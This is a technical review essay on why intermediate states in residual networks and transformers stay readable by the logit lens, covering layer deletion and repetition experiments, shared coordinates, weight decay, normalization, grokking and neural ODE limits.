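They tested how the states approach their final value by skipping the remaining blocks of a stage and passing the state straight to the next stage. The error fell smoothly as they let more blocks run. They also deleted blocks one at a time to see whether the blocks do similar work, and only deleting the very first made a noticeable difference. Finally, they applied the last block of each stage up to 16 more times. The error rose in every stage, though least in the first, whereas an iterative method would have stayed near its answer.

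Lippl and colleagues describe these networks as approaching the answer at a constant speed and then moving past it. So the states get closer to the final estimate with depth, as the refinement view predicts, but they don't settle there. A small network that used the same weights in every block also overshot, so the overshooting isn't due to each block having its own weights.

Lack of incentive is one possible reason, because training never rewards a network for staying put after its last block. Lippl and colleagues checked this by pushing networks toward iterative solutions in two ways. One was to make the blocks in a stage more alike. Every block started from the same weights, and each training update mixed the block's own update Δₜ with the average Δ̄ over all blocks in the stage:

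(1 − λ)Δₜ + λΔ̄

With λ = 0 the blocks learn independently, and with λ = 1 they remain identical. In their other method, Lippl and colleagues capped the Lipschitz constant of each block's added part f at 0.95. This constant is the smallest number C for which f(x) and f(y) are never more than C times as far apart as x and y. A map that always shrinks distances converges to a single fixed point when repeated.

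One version added f to the stage's original input each time, which guarantees convergence when the blocks are identical. The other kept the ordinary skip connection, x + f(x), for which the cap does not guarantee convergence. Both versions converged in practice. Repeating the last block hardly changed the error, and early readouts came close to the final accuracy sooner.

But the changes made the networks less accurate. Stronger coupling raised the error on CIFAR-10 and on a task with overlapping digits, where the researchers had expected repeated processing to help. The Lipschitz limit raised the error on CIFAR-10 in every configuration except a fully coupled network with 16 channels, which did equally well with and without it. Ordinary ResNets apparently benefit from not converging, at least on these tasks. Legible states don't require convergence, or the loss of accuracy that came with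 it here, because the early readouts of the ordinary networks were already meaningful.

### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers in language models

On Greff and colleagues' account, a transformer is one long stage because it has no conversions partway through. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion and reordering tests on four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, removing one whole block or swapping two neighboring blocks without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original next-token prediction accuracy.

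Swapping neighboring blocks did less damage than deleting a block. A block's contribution is evidently still useful when it arrives one step early or late, which suggests that a block doesn't generally need the previous block's exact output.

The first block was an exception in every model. Deleting or swapping it left the model almost unable to predict the next token. Lad and colleagues infer that the first block extends the embedding, moving the state from the embedding's coordinates into those of the residual stream. This may also explain why the input word vanishes from the readout right after the first layer, which bothered nostalgebraist. In some models, swapping the last two blocks was just as harmful, though GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same.

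Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages:

- **Detokenization.** Early blocks combine neighboring tokens into words and names. Attention in these blocks goes mainly to nearby tokens.
- **Feature engineering.** Blocks up to about the middle work out what the words mean in context. A simple classifier trained on the states can tell whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences, and it does best on states from the middle of the model. The logit lens is still very uncertain about the next token at that depth.
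- **Prediction ensembling.** From about the middle on, neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, and the logit lens moves steadily toward the final output. These neurons are densest at about 85 percent of the model's depth.
- **Residual sharpening.** In the last few blocks, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber them, and the model becomes more confident.

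This account describes broad trends, and Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries are approximate, that one block may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different routes. It still fits the image networks fairly well, with building first and refinement later. On this account, falling loss explains only part of what the blocks do, because during feature engineering the states gain content that a trained classifier can find while the prediction improves little.

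Redundant paths could also explain the robustness. Because every block adds to the same sum, a model contains many shorter paths from input to output that skip some of the blocks, and several paths may support the same prediction. Losing one path would then do little harm, even if no block was refining the output of earlier blocks. Lad and colleagues favor this explanation, and deletion experiments can't easily distinguish it from refinement.

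*Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss along the residual stream. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the beginnings of 330 English idioms and applied the logit lens after each layer to measure the probability of the true last word. The median loss fell at nearly every layer, whether or not the model's final prediction was correct. For the idioms it completed correctly, layers 20 to 38 contributed most to the fall in loss.

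A steadily falling median can hide abrupt changes in individual cases. For "pie in the", the top guess went through "midst", "pudding", "mouth" and "pie" before it became "sky" at layer 38. For "never", the top guess was "theless" for more than 30 layers, then "forget", and became the correct "mind" only after the last layer. The study also covers only one model, on which the logit lens was already known to work. The loss could hardly have fallen so steadily in a model like GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the same readout produces nonsense for the first two thirds of the layers.

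Lad and colleagues also took groups of five neighboring layers and ran each layer twice. Repeating layers in the second half of a model made its final prediction more confident, and repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent of the depth improved scores on some benchmarks. The repeats would have changed nothing if the states had already converged, so the states in language models, like those in the ResNets, seem to still be changing at the final layer.

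### Do the layers share coordinates?

John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the many researchers who justify the logit lens by calling the residual stream linear are confusing addition with linearity. Each state is a sum of what earlier blocks have written. But if someone adds a vector v to the state after block 10, the state after block 20 will not simply be the old one plus v, because blocks 11 to 20 now receive different inputs and produce different outputs. Their responses are nonlinear, mainly because of the MLPs and the normalization, so we can't predict from the architecture alone how large or orderly the change will be.

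Hewitt adds that a network without skip connections is also a sum in the same sense, because its current state equals the latest layer's output times one plus all the earlier outputs times zero. So being able to write the state as a sum can't be what makes a network legible. Hewitt concludes that there is no reason to assume in advance that the logit lens shows what a model is about to output, and that researchers should judge it by its results. He does think skip connections very likely make it easier to learn functions that use the additive flow of information.

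This rules out a proof from the architecture, but the weaker argument from the first section still holds. Because the sum with ones carries old contributions forward, while the sum with zeros discards them, a network that uses ones needs extra computation to change its coordinates. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models do this.

Belrose and colleagues measured drift between layers, but that drift could come either from rotating coordinates or from new information added along new directions. One can distinguish these by checking whether a single vector means the same thing at different layers.

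MLP neurons can be used to test whether layers share coordinates, because each neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). For instance, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a vector that favors "John", whether the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. If each layer had its own coordinates, adding that vector at a different layer should favor some unrelated word, just as the rotated "cat" state in the toy model came out as "dog". In the experiment described in the first section, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found their meaning mostly unchanged.

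They conclude that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis. This is better evidence for shared coordinates than a comparison of states would be, because the vector stays the same and only its location changes. It also meets Hewitt's demand for results, since an intervention includes the later blocks' nonlinear responses. Because the basis is only approximately fixed, the finding is compatible with the slow drift that the tuned lens corrects.

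In a very small experiment, Lippl and colleagues compared networks with and without skip connections, which the neuron experiment did not do. They gave the networks two numbers, the first multiplied by 1.5 and the second by 0.75, and trained them to recover the originals. When the researchers applied the final readout to earlier layers, it gave meaningless values in the network without skip connections, but values that moved smoothly toward the answer in the networks with them. Both kinds of network learned the task, so a difference in ability can't explain the difference in legibility.

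The two-part explanation predicts this result, but the task made it easy to get. The inputs were rescaled versions of the answers, so a network that carries its input forward may start close to the right values. A language model doesn't have this advantage, because the word it has just read is usually a poor guess at the next one.

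## Weight decay and many small steps

Skip connections make it easy for blocks to keep the same coordinates, but they don't limit how far a block moves the state. In the two-part explanation from *interpreting GPT*, weight decay is supposed to limit this movement, because it penalizes many small steps less than a single large one.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that L blocks together have to move a state a distance d in one direction, that block k moves it by sₖ, and that the squared weights of block k add up to sₖ². Since the steps sum to d, the total cost is

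Σ sₖ² = d²/L + Σ (sₖ − d/L)²

The last sum is zero when all steps are equal and positive otherwise, so equal steps give the smallest penalty, d²/L. For a move of 12, that penalty is 144 with one block, 36 with four blocks and 3 with 48 blocks.

Real layers act on the output of earlier layers, so their effects multiply. For example, suppose each layer in a chain has a single weight w, and the chain must turn 1 into 4. With skip connections, each layer computes x + wx, or (1 + w)x, so the factors (1 + w) must multiply to 4. In a plain chain, which has no skip connections, each layer computes wx, so the weights must multiply to 4. The table gives the sum of squared weights when all layers have the same weight.

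| Layers | Cost with skip connections | Cost without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 11.3 |
| 48 | 0.04 | 50.9 |

With skip connections, the weight-decay penalty keeps falling as layers are added, roughly in proportion to 1/L. For the plain chain, the penalty is lowest with three layers, at about 7.6. Beyond that, each extra layer needs a weight close to 1 just to pass the value along, which adds more to the penalty than spreading the computation over more layers saves.

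If weight decay drives w to zero, a layer with a skip connection returns its input unchanged, while a plain layer returns zero. Weight decay therefore pulls a layer toward leaving its input unchanged only if the layer has a skip connection, so the small-steps argument works only for networks with skip connections.

The chain has one weight per layer, but an MLP multiplies the state by two matrices in a row, and attention also writes to the residual stream through a product of two matrices. Suppose each layer computes x + abx instead. To add three times the input, a and b must multiply to 3. Making both √3 minimizes the weight decay penalty, a² + b², at 3 + 3 = 6. In general, the minimum penalty for adding s times the input is 2|s|, which grows in proportion to the size of the step rather than its square, so ten steps of 1 have the same total penalty as one step of 10.

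In the chain that must reach 4, the penalty now falls from 6 with one layer to 4, 3.3 and 3.0 with two, four and eight layers, and it never drops below about 2.8. The remaining saving comes entirely from compounding. For blocks built like those of a transformer, the case for many small steps is therefore much weaker than it looks from the sum of squares. Detours still add to the penalty, because every step does, but the penalty hardly affects how a network divides a direct route into steps.

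### Do states travel in straight lines?

Gai and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space*, give the argument a more general form. They treat the states of a whole dataset as a cloud of points that moves as it passes through the network. For n blocks, the transport energy of the movement is

energy = n × Σ average of |fₖ(xₖ₋₁)|², summed over blocks k = 1 to n

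where fₖ is what block k adds. The factor n makes networks of different depths comparable, since a straight path of length d in equal steps has energy d² whatever the number of blocks.

For a given starting cloud and final cloud, the lowest possible energy is the squared Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average squared distance the points of one cloud can move to form the other. A network reaches this minimum only if every state travels in a straight line at constant speed and reassigning destinations among the inputs would not lower the average squared distance.

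To connect energy to weight decay, Gai and Zhang take a block with two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and write ‖W‖² for the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The block can't move a state x further than its weights allow:

|f(x)| ≤ ½(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) |x|

If the states and the weights stay below some fixed size during training, it follows that

energy ≤ C n Σ (‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²)

for some constant C. For fixed depth, the right side has the same form as the weight decay penalty. In a plain network, the corresponding bound is

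energy ≤ C′ n Σ (1 + ‖W‖²)

The bound has an extra 1 because a plain layer with zero weights sends x to zero, which moves x by its full length. Weight decay can't remove this term.

An upper bound like this shows a bias toward low-energy paths, but not that training reaches the straight one, because the energy may lie far below the bound and need not fall when the bound does. Before squaring, the first inequality is the 2|s| rule again, under which a block's squared weights are at least twice its step length relative to the length of the state. Weight decay therefore limits the length of the path more directly than its energy. The shortest path is straight, but a network can cover it in equal steps or in one large step.

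Gai and Zhang tested the prediction on image classifiers and on plain versions of the same networks, made by removing the skip connections. To compute their line-shape score, they rescaled every step to length 1 and divided the number of steps by the distance between the ends of the rescaled path. A straight path scores 1, while ten steps at right angles to one another would score √10, or about 3.2.

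On handwritten digits, a network with five residual blocks and mild weight decay scored 1.12, so its states moved along nearly straight lines. Ten-block networks on CIFAR-10, where all states have the same size, show the effect of the decay setting.

| Weight decay | Line-shape score, ResNet | Line-shape score, plain | Training accuracy, ResNet | Training accuracy, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.79 | 20.2 | 63.0% | 52.1% |
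| 0.001 | 3.90 | 15.4 | 67.5% | 55.6% |
| 0.005 | 2.70 | 7.26 | 85.9% | 86.2% |
| 0.01 | 2.25 | 6.71 | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.66 | 5.77 | 89.1% | 92.1% |

The comparison between architectures is convincing. At a decay of 0.01, the ResNet's path is far straighter, and a difference in ability can't explain that because the two networks fit the training images about equally well.

The effect of weight decay is harder to judge. The paths get straighter as weight decay increases to 0.01, but training accuracy also rises from 63 to nearly 97 percent, so the networks being compared have learned very different amounts. Even the best ResNet score, 2.25, is closer to the score for ten perpendicular steps than to the score for a straight line.

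In better networks that shrank the states in four stages, paths were already fairly straight without weight decay. A little weight decay made them slightly straighter, and more made them less straight. On CIFAR-10 these ResNets scored 1.40 at zero decay, 1.18 at 0.001 and 1.87 at 0.01, where lower scores mean straighter paths. Test accuracy was highest at 0.005, where the score was 1.70.

Gai and Zhang also checked whether each image ended up at the destination that the most economical assignment would give it. In the ten-block ResNets on CIFAR-10, 83 percent of images did at a decay of 0.001. Raising the decay to 0.01 gave the best line-shape score, but only about 1 percent of images then reached their assigned destinations.

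The line-shape score doesn't measure step lengths, but Gai and Zhang report those separately for ten-block networks on CIFAR-100. If the steps were equal, each block of a ResNet would account for 10 percent of the movement. Without weight decay, the first block accounted for 26 percent and the others for 6 to 12 percent each. With weight decay of 0.005, the shares ranged from 6 to 18 percent. At 0.01, the first four blocks together accounted for less than 4 percent and the last four for 85 percent. At 0.1, the last block alone accounted for 72 percent.

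This contradicts the simple prediction that more weight decay makes steps more even. It fits the two-matrix calculation better, because a penalty proportional to step length does not prevent some blocks from contributing almost nothing.

### A cost for holding on to the state

Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, study networks in between the two kinds of chain. In their Leaky ResNets, the skip connection lets part of the old state fade at every layer:

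xₖ = (1 − c)xₖ₋₁ + Wₖσ(xₖ₋₁)

Here c is the leak and σ sets negative numbers to zero. The network is an ordinary ResNet with one weight matrix per block when c = 0, and a plain network when c = 1. Jacot and Kaiser call the total leak over all layers the effective depth, D.

A leak means that the network has to spend weights on keeping information as well as on changing it. To hold k independent numbers steady, a layer must rebuild each of them as it fades, and the squared weights this takes grow with k. The weight decay penalty then splits into two main parts, roughly

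cost = (D/2) × (number of dimensions) + (1/2D) × (speed)²

where speed is how quickly the states change from layer to layer, and the number of dimensions is how many independent directions the states of the whole dataset occupy. (A third term has little effect on how the speed varies.)

The two parts can conflict. The cost of movement favors a direct route from input to output, whereas the cost of holding the state favors a detour through states with few dimensions. As D grows, the detour wins, and the best path has a characteristic shape. The states jump quickly from the input to a low-dimensional form, change slowly through most of the layers, and jump again to the output. For large D, the speed at any layer is approximately

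speed ≈ D × √(k − k*)

where k is the number of dimensions at that layer and k* is the smallest number the network passes through. States that occupy more dimensions than necessary must therefore change quickly. The network can't save further by going to zero dimensions, because it would lose the information it needs for its answer.

Jacot and Kaiser trained 50-layer networks on an artificial function that compresses 20 numbers into 5 and expands them back to 20. The hidden states dropped to 5 dimensions in the middle of the network, and the layers at both ends took large steps. On a function that passes through 6 and then 3 dimensions, the states stayed at an intermediate dimension for a while about a third of the way through the network and reached 3 dimensions at about 70 percent. In both cases, weight decay produced steps of very uneven size.

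The first jump resembles one that puzzled nostalgebraist in GPT-2, where the input word suddenly disappears from the readout. Part of GPT-2's jump came from how nostalgebraist measured it. According to an addendum to the post, comparing each layer with the input instead of the output makes the jump much smaller.

It's too early to explain GPT-2 this way, though. Jacot and Kaiser say the pattern is harder to observe when the skip connection doesn't leak, and GPT-2's doesn't. They also prove that an ordinary ResNet with very large outputs is equivalent to a leaky one with smaller outputs. The standard loss for classifiers and language models keeps rewarding larger outputs, so the effective depth of an ordinary ResNet may slowly increase during training. But a transformer normalizes its final state before the unembedding, so making that state longer doesn't by itself raise the scores, and the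 equivalence may not carry over.

### How normalization changes weight decay

Both analyses assume that smaller weights do less. Normalization breaks this connection for many weights. If a network multiplies a state by a matrix W and normalizes the result, doubling W doubles the result and the normalization then removes the doubling. The loss L doesn't depend on the scale of W at all:

L(cW) = L(W) for any c > 0

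A network can then shrink W a thousandfold, and with it the penalty, while computing the same function. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, describe what weight decay does to such weights instead. Most large language models have used the optimizer AdamW, which changes a weight vector W at each step of training by the rule

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηu

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay and u is an update computed from the gradient. The first term shortens W by a fixed proportion. The update tends to lengthen it, because when scale doesn't matter the gradient is at right angles to W, and a sideways step from a point on a circle always lands outside the circle.

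After enough steps, the two effects balance. For a vector of C weights, the balance is at

‖W‖² ≈ ηC / (2λ)

The length of a layer's weight vector depends on the training settings and the number of entries in the vector, not on what the layer computes. A layer that transforms its input drastically ends up with weights as large as those of an equally wide layer that barely changes it, so weight decay no longer penalizes large changes more than small ones.

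What weight decay does control is how fast W turns. At the balance point, the average angle per step is about

√(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β))

where β is the momentum, which sets how strongly AdamW averages over recent gradients. With common settings (η = 0.0004, λ = 0.1 and β = 0.9), this comes to 0.12 degrees. Raising λ to 1 makes the weights about a third as long and lets them turn about three times as fast. Weight decay then works largely as a second learning rate.

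To test this, Kosson and colleagues replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the length of each weight vector constant and directly sets how fast it rotates. In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on web text, the loss was 3.18 with ordinary weight decay, 3.21 without it and 3.18 with the new rule. A small ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.2 percent with weight decay, 91.1 percent without it and 92.4 percent with the new rule. Most of the benefit of weight decay in these networks evidently doesn't depend on small weights.

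Kosson and colleagues also argue that weight decay helps by making the weights in all layers rotate at similar rates. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (Chou, 2025) casts doubt on this claim. Chou changed AdamW so that the part of an update perpendicular to the weights no longer affected their length, which should have disturbed the balance between layers. An image transformer trained this way reached 77.15 percent accuracy, versus 77.45 percent with ordinary AdamW, and its weights had almost the same lengths throughout training. Chou derives the same formula for the length at which the weights settle from a simpler assumption, that updates eventually become independent of the weights. In both accounts the ratio of learning rate to weight decay sets this length, although the accounts differ on the geometry.

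Transformers don't fit the ideal case exactly, because they normalize the state before a block reads it but not after the block writes to it. Doubling one block's output matrix doubles its contribution to the residual stream relative to the other contributions, which changes the function the network computes. Normalization cancels the change only when the embeddings and all the blocks' outputs grow together. Weight decay could therefore still limit the size of an individual block's step, as the two-part explanation requires.

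But a block has another way around the penalty. The normalization before a block multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ, and Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, point out that a network can shrink the next matrix and enlarge the gain without changing anything:

(W, γ) → (cW, γ/c)

Developers commonly exempt gains from weight decay, so a block can make a large change with small penalized weights.

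Experiments on real transformers suggest that much of the theory still holds despite these complications. In *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), stronger weight decay produced more frequent spikes in the training loss under five different normalization placements or designs. The proposed reason is that decay keeps shrinking weights whose scale hardly matters, until the training steps are too large relative to them.

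Wen and colleagues go further and drop weight decay for most of the network. Their method, Hyperball, keeps the norm of each attention and MLP matrix fixed at its initial value. They combined it with Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. On models with 1.2 billion parameters, the combination was 20 to 30 percent more token-efficient than AdamW at reaching a given loss, while Muon with ordinary weight decay was only about 10 percent more efficient.

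Under Hyperball, a block can't bring its output close to zero by shrinking its weights, although it could still lower its gains. If weight decay is what keeps steps small, models trained with Hyperball should have larger or less even steps and worse readouts. Weight decay remains common. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) describes frontier training as moving from AdamW to Muon and gives the example of Inkling, a large model that Thinking Machines Lab trained with Muon and a form of weight decay.

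### What weight decay changes in language models

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, mainly studied how well models adapt to later training, but they ran the kind of controlled comparison needed to study legibility. They trained Llama-2 models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with about 1 billion, varying only the weight decay within each group. The values ranged from 0 to as high as 10, and the usual default is 0.1.

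At every layer, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that separate states with flat boundaries. One probe classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another sorted news articles into four topics. Probes were generally more accurate on models trained with more weight decay, at every layer and in all five groups.

Better language modeling doesn't fully explain the more accurate probes. In the OLMo models trained longest, on 140 tokens per parameter, probe accuracy still tended to rise with weight decay, even though the loss worsened from 2.609 at a decay of 0.1 to 2.706 at 1.0. Han and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether clearer representations cause the better adaptation they observed. But they varied only weight decay, so weight decay caused the difference in the probes, directly or indirectly.

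This is the best evidence that weight decay makes states easier to decode in a language model, but it only partly supports the two-part explanation. Han and colleagues fitted a new probe for every layer, so their probes would work just as well if each layer had its own rotated coordinates, whereas the logit lens would fail. The result shows that information about sentiment and topic is easier to separate with a flat boundary. It doesn't show whether layers share coordinates or change the state in small steps. Sentiment and topic are also much broader categories than the specific words that a lens returns.

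Weight decay also affects the matrices inside attention. Each attention head compares positions using the product of two matrices, one for queries and one for keys. In *Weight Decay Induces Low-Rank Attention Layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) show that penalizing the squares of two factors amounts to penalizing the sum of the singular values of their product, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. This is the matrix version of the earlier rule that adding s increases the penalty by 2|s|. Penalizing the singular values pushes weak directions to zero, which lowers the matrix's rank, the number of directions it uses.

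Han and colleagues checked this on larger models by counting how many singular values it takes to reach 95 percent of their total. In the OLMo models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved this number for the query-key product, but the default of 0.1 left it almost as high as possible. The product through which attention writes to the residual stream stayed close to full rank even at 1.0. In the Llama models, that product's rank collapsed only at higher decay settings, and performance dropped sharply at the same point.

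A head that compares positions along fewer directions might be easier to describe, which would help with small circuits, but neither group measured this. The effect was nearly absent at the setting most developers use.

### Grokking

The clearest link between weight decay and a readable circuit comes from small networks that learn arithmetic. In 2022, Power, Burda and colleagues reported in *Grokking* that transformers trained on tables of modular arithmetic could fit all their training examples early, fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get those right. They called this delayed generalization grokking. For division modulo 97, training accuracy was nearly perfect within a thousand steps, but accuracy on new examples took close to a million steps to reach that level. Of the changes they tried, adding weight decay was especially effective at reducing the number of training examples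 a network needed to generalize.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer transformer that added two numbers a and b modulo 113, so that the result starts again from 0 after 112. The network turns each number into positions on circles, using sines and cosines at a few frequencies. It then combines them by the standard rules of trigonometry, so that the score of each candidate answer c depends on terms of the form

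cos(2πm(a + b − c)/113)

where m is a whole number. Every such term reaches its maximum when c is the right answer. At other values of c the terms partly cancel, and the right answer wins.

The sudden improvement came from gradual changes in the network. It first memorized the training examples, then built the trigonometric circuit alongside the memorized answers while its accuracy on new examples was still poor. That accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed the weights that stored the memorized answers. Less weight decay delayed grokking, and without any, the network didn't grok in these experiments.

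In this case weight decay did favor a circuit that people could read. A general rule needs less total weight than a separate record of thousands of sums, so a penalty on weights favors the rule. The network also had no normalization layers, so it couldn't avoid the penalty by rescaling its weights. This result concerns which solution the network learns. Because the network has only one layer, the result doesn't involve small steps or show how deep networks divide a solution among their blocks.

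Weight decay isn't always necessary for grokking either. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) produced it in a two-layer network that learned a polynomial through ordinary gradient descent without regularization. They attribute the delay in generalization to the network first fitting the training data with nearly fixed features and only later learning better ones.

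*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains why networks without regularization often fail to grok. The network's output scores keep growing after it has fitted its training examples, until rounding errors in the softmax make the gradient zero and learning stops. When the researchers prevented these errors, networks grokked without weight decay. So in some earlier experiments, weight decay may have mattered partly because it kept the scores small enough for training to continue.

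### Superposition and the missing comparison

Weight decay can also change how many features a network represents in its states. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay to control this in a toy model that must compress many features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With enough weight decay, the model represented the most frequent features with little overlap and ignored the rest. When they reversed the sign of the weight decay, so that it made the weights larger, the model represented all the features in overlapping directions.

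Less overlap should make individual directions easier to describe, but here the overlap fell because the model represented fewer features, so the resulting network isn't obviously better. Liu and colleagues also found strong overlap in the open language models they examined, so weight decay as developers ordinarily use it doesn't seem to prevent superposition.

No published study appears to compare logit lens readouts from otherwise identical models trained with different amounts of weight decay. The experiments on probes, attention rank, grokking and superposition do not test the central question of whether weight decay keeps intermediate states readable by the unembedding.

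The test would be fairly easy to run on models like those of Han and colleagues, which already include versions with zero weight decay. One could apply the plain logit lens and a tuned lens at every layer and record how far each block moves the state relative to the state's length. If nostalgebraist's account is right, the models without weight decay should take larger or less even steps, and the plain lens should start to give sensible predictions at a later layer. If weight decay mainly sets the effective learning rate, the readouts should differ little between models with similar loss.

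A second comparison could separate the effect of weight length from that of learning speed. According to the formulas for AdamW, doubling the learning rate and halving the weight decay leaves the turning rate of scale-invariant weights unchanged but makes them settle at twice the length. If small weights themselves improve legibility, the lens should work less well on the model with longer weights.

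## How smoothly computation changes from layer to layer

In the two-part explanation, weight decay matters because it's supposed to make a network's computation change gradually from layer to layer. Researchers have also measured gradual change directly, whatever its cause. A network's states are smooth if a token's vector changes only a little at each layer, and its weights are smooth if neighboring layers compute nearly the same function. nostalgebraist's argument is about smooth states, but much of the mathematics of deep residual networks is about smooth weights.

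Either a network's state or its weights can change smoothly from layer to layer without the other doing so. Suppose a number starts at 0 and each of N layers adds θ²/N to it, with the weight θ alternating between −1 and 1. Because θ² is always 1, the number rises to 1 in equal steps of 1/N, even though the weight changes sign at every layer. If every layer instead applies the same 90-degree rotation to the state, the weights stay constant but the state jumps at each layer.

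### The continuous limit

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a network with continuous depth instead of separate layers. To get one from a residual network with L layers, divide each update by L:

xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + (1/L) f(xₖ₋₁, θₖ)

Let s = k/L be the fraction of the depth covered so far. As L grows, the steps become shorter and more numerous. If the weights follow a fixed function θ(s) that varies slowly with depth, the states approach the solution of

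dx/ds = f(x, θ(s))

For example, if f(x) = x and the state starts at 1, one layer gives 2, four layers give 2.44 and 48 layers give 2.69. The continuous flow ends at about 2.72. "Slowly" means that neighboring layers' weights differ by at most K/L for some constant K. Under this condition, *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks Towards Neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the network's output differs from the flow's by at most a constant divided by L.

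Without the condition, the gap between the network and the flow may never close. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) gives the example of the weight that alternates between −1 and 1. Comparing the network with a flow requires filling in the weights between layers. A straight line from −1 to 1 passes through 0, and θ² averages only 1/3 along it, so the flow ends at 1/3 while the network ends at 1, however many layers there are. Filling in the layers' outputs instead closes this gap, but in another of the paper's examples that method leaves a gap of 1/2 at every depth.

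### Are trained weights smooth?

Sander and colleagues also prove that, in networks whose blocks are linear, neighboring layers that start with similar weights keep similar weights throughout training if the initial loss is small. Neighboring layers receive similar states and gradients, so training changes them in similar ways. In these networks, smoothness across layers after training therefore depends on smoothness at the start, but standard practice is to initialize each layer with its own random weights.

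Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, trained networks of many depths, up to 10,321 layers, and measured how the weights changed as depth increased. They found three patterns:

- **Smooth weights.** With tanh, a smooth activation function, the weights varied continuously with depth once the researchers corrected for their shrinking size. In the limit, the inputs to tanh become so small that tanh(x) is nearly x, which leaves a linear flow, not the usual neural ODE.
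- **Noisy weights.** With ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, the weights jumped from layer to layer around a slow trend. Removing the jumps raised the training loss about tenfold, so the network was using them.
- **Sparse weights.** In convolutional image networks with 8 to 121 blocks, the largest weights hardly shrank as depth increased. A few large weights remained, and no continuous limit fit, with or without noise.

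Only the convolutional networks used weight decay, and the smooth tanh networks had no explicit regularization. Weight decay is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for smooth weights, although these networks also differed in other ways.

Marion and colleagues separated the effects of activation function and initialization on CIFAR-10. In their weight-tied initialization, all layers start with the same random weights and then train separately. The researchers judged smoothness by looking at plots of individual weights across layers.

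| Activation | Initial weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Smooth after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | Tied | 56.5% | 59.8% | Yes |
| None (linear) | Independent | 56.1% | 59.6% | No |
| GELU | Tied | 80.5% | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 89.8% | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Tied | 97.4% | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 98.4% | 88.4% | No |

The trained weights were smooth only when the layers started with identical weights and the activation was smooth (GELU is a smooth approximation of ReLU). With GELU, the smooth network was almost 6 points less accurate on test images than the non-smooth one, and both ReLU networks were more accurate than either. GPT-2 uses GELU, but its layers start with independent weights, so these results give no reason to expect its trained weights to be smooth. Marion and colleagues didn't apply a readout to the intermediate states,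 so the experiment doesn't show whether smooth weights make those states easier to read.

States can still move in small steps when the weights aren't smooth. One test is to run the network backwards, estimating each earlier state by subtracting the update computed from the later one:

x̃ₖ₋₁ = x̃ₖ − (1/L) f(x̃ₖ, θₖ)

This is accurate only if the update hardly changes over one step. Sander and colleagues show that the error shrinks as 1/L when the updates are bounded and don't vary too sharply with the state, even if the weights jump between layers. Training a 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet photographs failed when they used states recovered this way in a stage of 23 blocks, but the method worked in much deeper networks. So at ordinary depths, the steps in an image network can be too large for the continuous approximation to be useful.

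### Step sizes in language models

Standard transformers don't divide their updates by the number of layers. In GPT-2 XL, the length of the state grows almost exponentially, by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. (The first position in the text behaves differently.) Each layer must therefore add a vector at least 4.5 percent as long as the state. If the vector is at right angles to the state, as when a layer writes something new, the same growth requires a relative length of

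√(1.045² − 1) ≈ 0.30

A step of that size turns the state by about 17 degrees. With steady exponential growth, the relative step size can stay constant while the absolute steps get about five times longer. But by the sum-of-squares argument for weight decay, the absolute steps should be of equal length. The attention weights that write to the residual stream grow with depth at about the same rate, even though a penalty on large weights should discourage this growth.

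Normalization may explain the growth. It removes the state's length from a block's input, so the block can't easily write the exact vector that would cancel old content. The block can more easily write a larger vector that makes the old content relatively small. If no later layer reinforces a contribution from layer 5, its size relative to the state would fall to about a fifth of its original value by layer 41. In some other models, though, the state gets shorter across some layers.

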